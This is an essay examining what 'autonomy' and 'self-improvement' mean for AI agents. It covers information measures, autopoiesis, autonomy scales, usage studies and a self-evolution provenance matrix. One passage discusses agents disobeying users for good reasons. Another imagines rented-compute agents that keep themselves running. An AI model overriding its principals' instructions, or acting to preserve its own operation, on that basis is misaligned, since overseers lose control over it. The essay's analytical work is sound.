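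- The adder keeps its state if the input is 0 and flips it if the input is 1, an operation that engineers call XOR. Someone who knows only the input has no idea what comes next, because the present state could be either. The present state again removes one bit, so A₀ = 1.

The flipper is an oscillator, like a light that blinks on and off, and it gets the highest score possible for one bit. Yet it doesn't regulate or respond to anything. Its score depends on the coin toss at the start. If we knew that it had started at 0, its later states would all be certain, and A₀ would be 0. The bit that the formula counts is therefore a memory of the coin toss, which the flipper didn't control. In a 2009 summary of this research, Bertschinger reports a close relationship between autonomy, measured this way, and memory.

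The adder is a worse case for the measure, because an operator who can see its state can put it in any state she likes by choosing the input. Bertschinger and colleagues recognised this type of problem, and say the measure works well only if the system can't influence its environment and the two don't act "synergetically", as the adder's state and input do. When they do act this way, they say, the result can't be attributed to either the system or the environment alone.

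For a system that fully controls its environment, they recommend leaving the environment out and using A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ). This gives the adder 0, because its current state, without the input, gives no information about its next state. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) split the measure that includes the environment into information that only the system's state can supply and information that is available only when both state and input are known. They suggest that the first may be the better measure of autonomy.

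| Device | A₀ | A* | Supplied by the state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adder | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The refinement corrects the adder's score but leaves the flipper with the maximum. The formula gives higher scores for greater independence from the environment, and the flipper doesn't respond to its environment at all, whereas a useful regulator has to.

The measure can still be informative about learned agents. Ingel and colleagues trained a small neural network with a memory to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, and varied how often they hid the pattern. When it was visible at least half the time, the network's past supplied only a small part of the information about its next state. When they hid it more often, the network's past supplied most of that information. They then replaced a fifth of the visible symbols with wrong ones. Among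 networks that had trained with the pattern mostly hidden, those that relied more on their own state tended to handle the errors better. If "autonomous" means a high score, calling an agent autonomous therefore gives some information about how it will handle bad observations.

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) raises the problem of how much of a system's past to include when measuring its autonomy. Albantakis used simulated evolution to produce tiny networks that follow a path. Given their last four inputs, networks whose task required memory scored about one bit, and the others scored about zero. But that bit probably came from earlier inputs, so a longer record might reduce the score to zero. With a long enough record, the measure may detect only random noise. Similarly, someone with a copy of the repair agent and every prompt it ever received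 could attribute nothing to the agent except the output of its random-number generator.

The score also depends on what counts as part of the environment. If a lamp attached to the flipper shows its previous state, and the lamp counts as environment, A₀ drops from 1 to 0, although the flipper works exactly as before. This happens because the flipper's next state always equals its previous one, so the lamp is enough to predict it. A* would restore the 1, but neither formula is right when the system and its environment influence each other, as they do when the repair agent edits files that later appear in its prompts. For such cases, Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version, which requires knowing how the parts interact. For example, covering the lamp would show that the flipper works without it.

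None of these versions determines what belongs to the system. Bertschinger and colleagues call the division between system and environment "seemingly innocent". If the repair agent's memory file counts as environment, the agent's model is close to the copier, since the prompt fixes everything except the random choices. If the file counts as part of the agent, the agent's past makes a difference. In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues later looked for a way to test whether a proposed division is justified. Some biologists and philosophers think organisms make the division themselves.

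### Systems that produce their own parts

Boden (2008), in *Autonomy: What is it?*, calls autonomy a "buzz-word" in research on artificial life and warns that attempts to clarify it might not agree. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, sort these attempts into two groups. Behavioural accounts are based on what a system does, such as working without human intervention, and almost any robot can satisfy them. Constitutive accounts are based on how a system comes into existence and maintains itself.

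The constitutive tradition began in the 1970s with the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make components, and these components continually regenerate the network and separate the system from its surroundings. A cell is the standard example. Its enzymes build the fats in its membrane, and the membrane stops the enzymes from drifting away. If either process failed for long, the other would fail too.

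Varela later proposed a broader definition of autonomy, which requires processes that depend on one another and form a recognisable unit but need not make anything physical. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have developed a stricter version based on constraints, which are structures, such as enzymes or pipes, that channel a flow of matter or energy without being used up by it. In an organism, each constraint depends on others that the organism also maintains, whereas a pipe depends on people to install and repair it.

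Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, draw three conditions for being an agent from this tradition. The system must define itself as an individual, be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, and regulate that activity by some norm. The second condition doesn't require the agent to supply all the energy. A gliding bird, for example, meets it by steering with tiny movements while the wind carries it.

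They defend the first condition with an argument that draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who said that an artefact's identity is "accorded" to it by others:

1. An agent must be distinct from its environment.
2. Suppose that an observer has to draw the distinction, as when someone decides that a desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace.
3. The observer must then be a distinct individual already.
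4. If a second observer has to pick out the first, the second needs a third, and so on for ever.
5. So some individuals must distinguish themselves from their surroundings without an observer's help.

Steps 1 to 5 give a good reason to think that organisms' boundaries don't depend on anyone's choice. But Barandiaran and colleagues require every agent to meet the condition, which doesn't follow. As long as some individuals define themselves, they can draw boundaries around other things, so a robot whose boundary came from its designers might still be an agent.

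Defenders think this account gives "self" real content because it gives a different answer to who sets the target. A broken thermostat lets the room get cold but stays in one piece, whereas a cell that stops regulating itself soon ceases to exist. Froese and colleagues quote Maturana and Varela's remark that an autopoietic machine is a kind of homeostat that holds its own organisation constant. Such a system's target is its own continued existence, and no engineer had to choose it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, goes further and argues that these systems ground their own form of causation, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

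In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the three conditions to large language models and concluded that they aren't autonomous agents. A model isn't produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it, because its parameters stay the same while it runs. It doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It also partly fails the remaining condition, because prompts have to start it and then steer it. They call a model a "library-that-talks" and compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on written notes. They also discuss memory, planning, tools and other additions that engineers use to turn models into agents.

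A memory file weakens one of these points, because the repair agent's past runs then affect it through its notes. It still doesn't produce its own parameters or choose its own goal. Barandiaran and Almendros also acknowledge that language models fit well under an older theory, which defines minds by how they process representations. Their conclusion therefore depends on accepting the biological account.

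### A flame, a bacterium and an agent with bills to pay

A candle flame partly maintains itself. Its heat melts the wax, the molten wax climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour supplies more heat. Hot air rises and draws in fresh oxygen. If any of these processes stops, so do the rest. Most people don't want to call a flame autonomous, so anyone who defines autonomy in terms of self-maintenance needs to explain why a flame doesn't qualify.

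Varela held that a system either is autopoietic or isn't. A candle flame isn't, since it makes neither the wick nor the wax and doesn't produce its own boundary. Froese and colleagues report Mark Bickhard's view that a system is autonomous to the extent that it actively contributes to its own persistence, so the flame has a low degree of autonomy on his view. They also cite Barandiaran and Moreno, who think self-organisation needs only one constraint that the system itself produces, while autonomy needs an increasing number. The flame maintains one pattern of flow, but it has no other process to switch to when the wax runs low.

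A bacterium builds its own enzymes and membrane from food, and it responds when food runs low. Many bacteria swim in a straight line for a moment, tumble, and set off in a random direction. If the concentration of sugar has been rising, they tumble less often, so on average they move towards the sugar. The homeostat similarly made random changes when things went badly. But some bacteria swim just as readily towards chemicals that they can't digest. On the biological account, this is a mistake by the bacterium's own standard, because swimming towards those chemicals doesn't help it maintain itself.

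*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) contrasts bacteria, which adapt in order to survive, with machine-learning systems, which work within objectives that people set in advance. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because a bacterium's genes also determine in advance what it will swim towards. A better way to distinguish them is by whether a system's upkeep depends on how well it acts. A bacterium's does, but the repair agent's parts would be just as sound if it failed every test.

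Suppose the company lets the repair agent charge customers for each repair, and the harness spends the income on renting the processors the agent runs on. If the balance reaches zero, the rental firm switches the agent off. The agent's repairs now pay for the processing that makes further repairs possible.

A bacterium makes its parts, whereas the agent rents its hardware and received its parameters from a developer. This difference matters more than the fact that someone could restart the agent from a saved copy, since laboratories freeze bacteria for years and then revive them. Because the agent doesn't make its parts, it doesn't qualify under the stricter definitions. It might qualify under Varela's broader one, but the loop runs through the customers and the rental firm, so the smallest system that maintains itself would have to include them. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points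 out that the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues don't mention being alive, and considers whether systems that contain people could meet them.

The source of the agent's target is also harder to trace. If its prompt includes an instruction to keep the balance above zero, somebody set the target, as Ashby did for the homeostat. Without such an instruction, the agent may keep doing low-paid repairs until the money runs out. But if a thousand slightly different agents started in business together, those still running a year later would mostly be ones that took better-paid work when funds were low. Nobody would have chosen that tendency, but anyone who knew how the agents paid for their processing could have predicted it.

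### Self-maintenance as a mechanism

The main objection to treating this kind of "self" as something beyond mechanism is that an engineer can write the whole arrangement down. The engineer would list the system's parts and draw an arrow from one part to another if the second would decay or disappear without the work of the first. The system maintains itself if every part has an arrow from another part and an arrow to another part. In a cell, arrows run from the enzymes to the membrane and back. In a heating system, the sensor affects the boiler, the boiler affects the room, and the room affects the sensor, but there are no such arrows, because the sensor doesn't decay when the boiler is off.

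Descriptions of machines usually leave out how the parts were made, because a factory made them. Calling a machine "self-maintaining" can therefore add information. A good description of a cell already includes how the cell makes its parts, so calling the cell self-maintaining adds nothing.

Research on simulated systems supports the objection. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of an autopoietic system in 1974. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* uses the glider from Conway's Game of Life as a toy example of a minimal individual that persists. It explains changes in the number of gliders in terms of their creation, persistence and destruction, all of which result from one rule for cells. In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) analysed a model of the cell cycle and calculated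 its "causal borders" by finding the set of elements that most strongly constrain one another as a whole. If their method works, even a boundary that no observer chose can be derived from a description of the mechanism. The method comes from a disputed theory of consciousness, but the objection only requires that some method of this kind exist.

Some defenders reply that a simulated cell isn't alive, just as a simulated storm isn't wet. Froese and colleagues report that several researchers think computational systems can't be autopoietic even in principle, and that the question is still open. But if those researchers are right, it shows only that the mechanism must be physical. A chemist's description of a real cell would still include every process that keeps it in existence.

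Barandiaran's claim that norms take the place of laws is harder to assess. We can learn from a description of the bacterium that it will die unless it finds sugar. This is a conditional, like the fact that a room will cool unless the boiler runs. The conditional about the room matters because the householder wants the room warm. The one about sugar shapes what bacteria do without anyone wanting anything, because bacteria alive today descend from those that found enough food. This explains why they behave as if finding sugar were a goal, but it doesn't follow that they ought to find it.

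## What engineers mean by an autonomous AI agent

The repair agent isn't autonomous on the biological account, because it doesn't make its own parts or choose its own goal. Engineers who call it autonomous usually accept both facts. They mean that it works without anyone's help or control, which is the independence reading of "self-". Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, reports that "autonomy" in AI and robotics generally means the capacity to operate independently of human guidance, and that people who use the word this way assume the agent has a fixed goal. He finds this notion "oddly weak" by the standards of philosophy.

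Recent definitions of autonomy differ mainly in whose input the agent works without and what kind of input it is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance from anyone. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the agent can act without a person approving each step. Lassiter and Bent also quote OpenAI, which describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic is contrasting agents with software whose programmers fixed the order of the steps in advance, although its wording sounds like a claim about self-direction.

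*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions of an agent from computer science, the oldest from 1995. Only Franklin and Graesser's has the agent pursue "its own agenda". In Wooldridge's, agents act autonomously "in order to meet their design objectives", so by definition someone else chooses their goals.

### The repair agent on four scales

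Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. The user is whoever makes the request, whether a person or another agent. They name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator here is a user who directs the work, not the company that deploys the agent. They illustrate the levels with a single imagined request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and computer the same throughout.

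- At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises an article on request.
- At level 2, they edit a plan together and divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of the agent's work.
- At level 3, the agent plans and carries out the work but asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can comment but can't take over.
- At level 4, the agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a login screen, or when a decision needs a signature.
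- At level 5, the agent produces the whole report. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

The repair agent is at level 5 because none of its seven steps requires input or approval from the company, and during a run the company can only halt it. If the harness held each patch until an employee accepted it, the agent would be at level 4.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their scale, A.0 to A.5, from the levels of driving automation. They measure independence from a "principal", the person or group that would otherwise direct the agent. At A.3 the agent does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. At A.5 it does everything with no oversight or control. The repair agent seems to belong at A.4, since it works alone on one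 kind of task in one program and the company can still stop it. An off-switch is compatible with the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale but hard to reconcile with A.5, which excludes any control by the principal.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) grades an agent's ability to make decisions independently of a human teammate, from L0 to L5. An L2 agent acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks, like a robot vacuum cleaner that needs help to resume after a pause. An L3 agent also decides when to hand control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound alone but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 agent works continuously, though a person can override it, like a warehouse robot inside a fence.

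The repair agent fits the description of L4 well but can't do what L3 requires. It stops after fifty rounds whatever state the program is in, and it has no step for recognising a failure it can't fix and calling an employee. If each level includes the abilities of the level below, the repair agent is only at L2. *Agents of Chaos*, which uses Mirsky's scale, describes a similar mismatch between what its language-model agents could do with their tools and how well they recognised when to defer to a person.

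In *The 7 Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues say they think it is a mistake to treat autonomy as one quantity. They distinguish self-directedness (freedom from outside control) from self-sufficiency (the ability to take care of oneself). The repair agent is largely self-directed during a run, because nobody tells it which failure to work on. It is less self-sufficient, because it relies on tests that employees wrote.

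| Scale | Independent of whom (*b*) | In what (*c*) | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user | Planning, advising, approving | Level 5 of 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The principal | Doing tasks, making critical decisions, overseeing | A.4, one below the top |
| Mirsky | A human teammate | Making decisions, including when to hand over | L4, or L2 if the levels are cumulative |
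| Bradshaw and colleagues: self-directedness | Anyone outside | Controlling the agent | High during a run |
| Bradshaw and colleagues: self-sufficiency | Anyone outside | Helping the agent cope | Moderate |

People who assign the repair agent different levels are filling in *b* and *c* differently, but readers can't see this from the numbers. A customer who hears only that the agent is "level 4" can't tell whether an employee approves its patches, because on one scale level 4 means that someone approves them and on another it means only that someone could step in.

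None of the four scales requires an agent to choose its own goal. Mirsky assumes that every agent above L0 has a "persistent mission", and treats a fully autonomous agent that rejected its mission as disobedient. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider agents that generate their own goals, but put them at the top of a separate scale of goal complexity. Unlike those scales, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reserves the highest of its three levels for AI that can develop its own objectives, so the repair agent does not reach that level.

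Mirsky is mainly interested in agents that disobey for good reasons. Trainers teach a guide dog to refuse when its handler tells it to walk in front of a car. The dog then acts independently of the handler's (*b*) command (*c*), but it still serves the mission its trainers gave it. A repair agent that refused an employee's request to delete an awkward test would be doing the same. On this usage, an autonomous agent may override an instruction as well as work without one.

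### Why autonomy and capability come apart

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run in the background all day without supervision, while one with a browser, a code editor and a stronger model may have to consult its user before every action. The first can do much less, but it is more autonomous by their definition. The company could move the repair agent down a level by adding a few lines to the harness, without changing the model's parameters.

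Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency matters in practice. An agent that is more self-directed than self-sufficient will carry on alone with work it can't do. If it is more self-sufficient than self-directed, it will keep interrupting people to ask about work it could have finished.

The separation isn't complete, though. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent operates, and that the developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool, because the tool can create new occasions for seeking approval. They also propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a threshold. If it doesn't, a standby user helps in the ways typical of level 4, then level 3, and so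 on until the agent passes.

Suppose the threshold is 90%, and the repair agent can ask a standby employee for help. It repairs 95% of easy failures alone, which puts it at level 5. It repairs 60% of hard ones alone, 70% when the employee approves or rejects its proposals, and 92% when she also gives advice, which puts it at level 3. The agent's design is the same in both tests. So the evaluation measures how much help the agent needs, which is close to self-sufficiency, while the definition was about how much help its design calls for. An agent can score high on one and low on the other.

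### Measuring autonomy from an agent's code

If autonomy is a matter of design, it might be visible in the code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling agents from language models. They didn't run any of the agents, which kept costs low and avoided the risks of running them.

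They scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern the agent's possible impact: the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the agents in the system take turns, whether a person is in the loop, and what users can see of the agents' work. They based each score on a setting in the code. For example, AutoGen's human input setting determines whether an agent asks a person after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never.

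Three researchers scored the applications and then reached a consensus. Seven of the ten got the highest score for working without a person in the loop, and eight got the highest score for actions because they could run arbitrary code. None got the highest score for being hard to observe, since all kept at least some logs.

Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the three raters agreed. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Overall kappa was 0.64, which is usually considered substantial agreement.

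| Attribute | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| How agents take turns | 0.67 |
| Person in the loop | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

An agent's actions can be hard to rate from a list of its tools, because what it can do may depend on how the tools combine. A rater who looks at the repair agent's list will give it the middle score, for agents limited to particular tools. But running a test executes whatever code is in the file, and the agent can edit the file first, so it can run any code and deserves the highest score. Cihon and colleagues attribute the low figure for actions to a similar problem, in which developers add their own tools and the framework's settings don't show them.

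An accurate setting can also mislead, because one agent may consult a person at every step while directing a dozen others that never do. Ten applications is a small sample, and Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how users and agents interact. The result still gives the independence reading some support, because the raters agreed fairly well about whether a person was in the loop. They probably would not have agreed that well if they had been asked how far each agent governed itself.

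### Measuring autonomy from records of use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used agents rather than what the code allowed. Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One measure is how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from 25 minutes or slightly less in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

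Anthropic points out that this increase didn't jump when new models came out, so better models probably don't fully explain it. People may also have grown to trust the agent or given it bigger jobs. But duration is a poor measure of independence, as Anthropic acknowledges. One of its models has a fast mode that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn were spent entirely on producing text, the fast mode would cut it to 18 minutes, even though the agent would still make all the same decisions.

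Records of approval are closer to what engineers mean. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. The agent therefore became more autonomous as its users gained experience if autonomy is measured by approvals, but less autonomous if it is measured by interruptions. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each action. These users don't fit any of Feng and colleagues' roles very well, because approvers wait for the agent to ask and observers can't redirect it.

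Anthropic also had Claude, its language model, rate 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Routine monitoring of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk, though some of these actions may have been simulated. Anthropic gave Claude no strict criteria for the scores and recommends using them only for comparison. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person in the loop, but this figure is probably too high, because a manual check showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

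A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), separates decisions by type instead of giving a single score. It draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, divided them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Whether Claude Code works "by itself" therefore depends on which decisions the speaker means. It also depends on the user, since a typical prompt from an expert led to twelve actions, compared with five for a novice.

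In the earlier study, Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment, not of a model, because the model's behaviour, the user's supervision and the product's design all affect it. Calling the repair agent "autonomous" can therefore add something to a description of its software, since someone could know every line of the harness and every parameter of the model without knowing whether an employee reads the saved patches in the morning. Zhu and Cai's S = (M, H, E, U) includes that employee under U, and once the description covers what she does, the word adds no further fact.

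### Official wording

SAE International's standard for driving automation, J3016, defines six levels by what the person in the car must still do. At level 2 the driver has to stay engaged, at level 3 the driver must be ready to take over, and at level 5 the car needs no driver under any conditions. SAE advises against calling systems at any level "autonomous" or "self-driving". According to SAE, "autonomous" once meant having the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but it gradually became a synonym for "automated", and this looser use conceals whether a car depends on outside sources, for instance for data about the road ahead. SAE considers a car that does so cooperative rather than autonomous. SAE adds that autonomy in law means self-governance, whereas driving systems follow algorithms and their users' commands.

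SAE's objection about outside data is another case where *b* and *c* are unspecified. A car may drive without a person steering and still need a distant server to supply its map. SAE's six levels are a good example of what Carnap called explication, since they replace "autonomous" with exact terms that keep the useful part of its meaning.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines an AI system partly by its design to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Cihon and colleagues quote the Act's explanation that such systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and can operate without human intervention. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system meets this condition if it generates an output by itself from inputs that a person typed in, and fails only if people control it manually throughout. Both the repair agent and a spam filter easily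 meet it.

A 2005 guideline from the American standards agency NIST, which Cihon and colleagues also discuss, applies the term "fully autonomous" to a system that should be able to complete its mission with nobody stepping in, provided that the mission has a defined scope. The repair agent probably meets this definition too, because "keep these tests passing tonight" is a defined scope. NIST's wording puts the repair agent at the maximum, while the EU's puts it somewhere above a minimum that nearly all AI systems reach. The EU's threshold is used to decide what the Act covers, but it doesn't show how one agent differs from another.

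### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to its owner's computer and messaging apps. Li and colleagues say that OpenClaw can operate as high as level 4 on a five-level scale. At that level, an agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from start to finish. People had directed some of the Moltbook posts that spectators shared as examples of what agents say when nobody is directing them.

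"The agent posted this autonomously" meant that the agent wrote the post without its owner (*b*) telling it what to write (*c*). The claim could therefore be true of one post and false of the next, even if the same model produced both. Suppose an agent proposes that agents invent a private language. If it did so after reading other posts, the proposal is some evidence about how such agents behave together, but if its owner typed "suggest a secret language", it is mainly evidence about the owner.

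The claim can also be checked. The best evidence would be a record of the owner's messages to the agent. Without one, an investigator could look at the timing of the agent's posts. An agent that visits the site on a timer will post at fairly regular intervals, and messages from its owner would tend to break the pattern. Neither method would show that the agent had an agenda of its own, but the claim doesn't depend on that. Studying OpenClaw couldn't settle the matter, because a level on a scale indicates what the software permits, not what happened on a particular afternoon.

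### "Independent, not autonomous"

Some philosophers think engineers should give the word up. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and genuine free will.
2. Human beings have all three, because they can reflect, create ethical principles and answer for what they do.
3. Robots and AI systems have none of them, because programming and external inputs determine their actions.
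4. So they are not autonomous, and it is better to call them independent.

Step 2 isn't needed for the conclusion, but it makes step 3 harder to defend. If having causes is enough to rule out free will, people have free will only if their own actions lack such causes. List and many others deny that free will requires this. Someone could still accept on other grounds that today's agents aren't morally responsible. The argument then depends on step 1, which is plausible for autonomy in Kant's sense, where the will gives itself its law, but false for autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it. An engineer can accept that the repair agent has no moral responsibility and still truthfully report that no user was involved.

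The argument is stronger as advice about language, since the article warns that people may use the word to avoid responsibility for what their machines do. But readers who take the word in its philosophical sense don't all draw the same conclusion. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) argue that people fear autonomous machines because they imagine an agent free of all constraints, including ethical ones. In the tradition they prefer, ethical constraints are part of autonomy, so a truly autonomous machine would be ethical.

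"Independent" is also ambiguous, which is the problem it was meant to solve. The article's example is a care robot that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. The robot doesn't depend on a nurse to prompt it, but it does depend on a doctor to prescribe the medicine. If a speaker calls the robot "independent", the listener has to guess whether that means independent of the nurse or of the doctor.

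### Whether levels of autonomy are incoherent

Hood (2025), in *The Autonomy Threshold*, makes a more ambitious claim, that no existing artificial system is autonomous and that grading autonomy makes no sense. The main steps are these:

1. A system is autonomous if and only if it generates its own final standard of success and no outsider has the authority to override that standard.
2. Every deployed AI system gets its final standard from outside, through a loss function, a reward signal or human oversight.
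3. So no deployed AI system is autonomous.
4. Independence in operation comes in degrees, but independence in evaluation is all or nothing.
5. So scales with levels of autonomy, such as SAE's, are incoherent.

Hood calls step 1 a theorem, but it works as a definition, so anyone who uses the word differently can reject it. Step 2 is true of the repair agent because the company decided that passing the tests counts as success. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2.

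Step 5 doesn't follow. The scales Hood criticises grade independence in operation, which comes in degrees by step 4, so the argument shows at most that the scales have the wrong name. Being the tallest person in a room is also all or nothing, but we can still measure people's height.

Step 4 is doubtful as well. Suppose the company let the repair agent decide what counts as a good repair in nine of a program's ten modules and kept the final say over the tenth. That looks like partial independence in evaluation. Hood could reply that any remaining authority to override is disqualifying. This has some force, since a slave whose master never interferes is still a slave. But "autonomous" would then describe who has power over the agent. An agent that already generated its own standard could become autonomous because its owner lost the password needed to override it, even though its behavior stayed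 the same.

### Whether to drop the word from debates about moral agency

Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, discusses the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who allow machines to be autonomous in an engineering sense and reserve a moral sense for human beings. Tollon thinks that both senses cause trouble in debates about whether machines can be moral agents. The case against the engineering sense draws on work by Richard Alterman:

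1. In the engineering sense, a system is autonomous when it acts independently of human control.
2. People get a system ready and then run it, but when an error occurs they take it back to be fixed. Development therefore alternates between the two stages.
3. How intelligent the system is depends on both stages, so the credit belongs to people and machine together.
4. So there is no clear line between the system's autonomous and non-autonomous states, and "autonomous" fails to describe AI systems at the level of design.

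The first three steps are reasonable, but they don't establish the fourth. Employees can rewrite the repair agent's harness on Monday afternoon and leave the agent alone that night. They deserve much of the credit for that night's repairs, even though none of them was directing the agent at the time. Tollon recommends asking how a system's behaviour might be independent of its designers, which is the engineers' claim with the designers as *b*. He also allows that the word may apply when we describe systems rather than design them.

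Tollon objects that Johnson bases the moral sense of "autonomous" on a kind of human freedom that isn't deterministic. Philosophers dispute whether such freedom exists, so anyone who uses the word in her sense would first have to settle the debate about free will. This is a good reason to avoid Johnson's version, but the argument doesn't apply to the less demanding accounts Tollon mentions, such as acting according to one's aims or acting free of coercion.

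In one of Tollon's own examples, someone programs a location into a military drone, which flies there and strikes without further human control. The location turns out to be full of civilians. Tollon says the drone was autonomous from take-off but wasn't morally responsible, because the mistake was human. The example contradicts the University of Cape Town's first premise, and it works only because "autonomous" clearly means here that nobody steered the drone after take-off.

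### A thin sense can still be informative

Engineers can concede to all three critics that the engineering sense of "autonomous" is thin. It leaves out values, self-given laws and answerability, and mostly means that some contribution is missing. "Cordless" also mostly means that something is missing, but a buyer can infer from it that a drill needs charging and will run down in the middle of a job. Similarly, a bank that knows an agent is at Feng and colleagues' level 5 can predict that nobody will get a chance to object before the agent deletes a file. The prediction holds for agents with very different models and harnesses, so the word has functional content.

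"Autonomous" is less useful to a customer who doesn't know which scale the speaker has in mind. A company can avoid this problem by saying what people don't do. For example, "Nobody approves its patches" is about as short as "it works autonomously", and a customer can check it.

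## Self-improvement specified by who supplies the goals, feedback and updates

"Nobody approves its patches" can replace "autonomous" because it names one contribution that people don't make. "Self-improving" needs a longer replacement because improvement involves several contributions: picking the tasks the agent learns from, judging the results, and writing the change. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) gives the fullest replacement so far, a table of who supplies each one.

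The table has a row for each contribution (*c*) and a column for each contributor (*b*), so it specifies everything that the independence reading of "self-" leaves open.

### The loop and its five tests

Jiang uses the word "self-evolving" and describes self-evolution as a cycle:

1. A goal sampler picks some tasks.
2. The agent attempts them.
3. A feedback function turns the record of the attempts into scores, preferences or written criticism.
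4. An update rule uses the record and the feedback to change the agent, and the changed agent begins the next cycle.

Let Aₖ be the agent in cycle k, Dₖ the record of its attempts and V(Dₖ) the feedback. Leaving out the history of earlier cycles, which the update rule f can also use, the next agent is

Aₖ₊₁ = f(Aₖ, Dₖ, V(Dₖ)).

Four criteria decide whether such a cycle is what Jiang calls an autonomous learning loop.

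- Autonomy: while the loop runs, no person supplies a label, a verdict, an approval or an action.
- Freshness: the experience comes from the agent's current policy, give or take a short lag, and not from a fixed dataset.
- Durability: the update changes something that outlasts the task, such as the model's parameters, its long-term memory or its tools, and the agent then acts differently on at least one goal.
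- Recurrence: the loop goes round more than once, and each cycle starts from the agent that the last one produced.

An agent can meet all four criteria without running any part of the loop itself. A robot might practise tasks from a fixed list while a simulator scores it and a standard training algorithm adjusts it. Jiang therefore adds a fifth test, self-reference, which requires the agent to supply at least one of the goals, the feedback or the updates. A loop that meets the four criteria but fails this test is a "fixed loop". An agent that writes its own lessons passes even if it cannot tell that it wrote them, because self-reference here doesn't require a first-person thought.

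### The provenance matrix

Jiang records the suppliers in a "provenance matrix" of ones and zeros. Column H stands for people who contribute while the loop runs, and column B ("bootstrap") for whatever people set before the loop started. Column E is the environment, including any process that generates tasks, and column A is the agent. A row can contain several ones.

Jiang's first example is SimpleVLA-RL, which trains models that control robots.

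| SimpleVLA-RL | H | B | E | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
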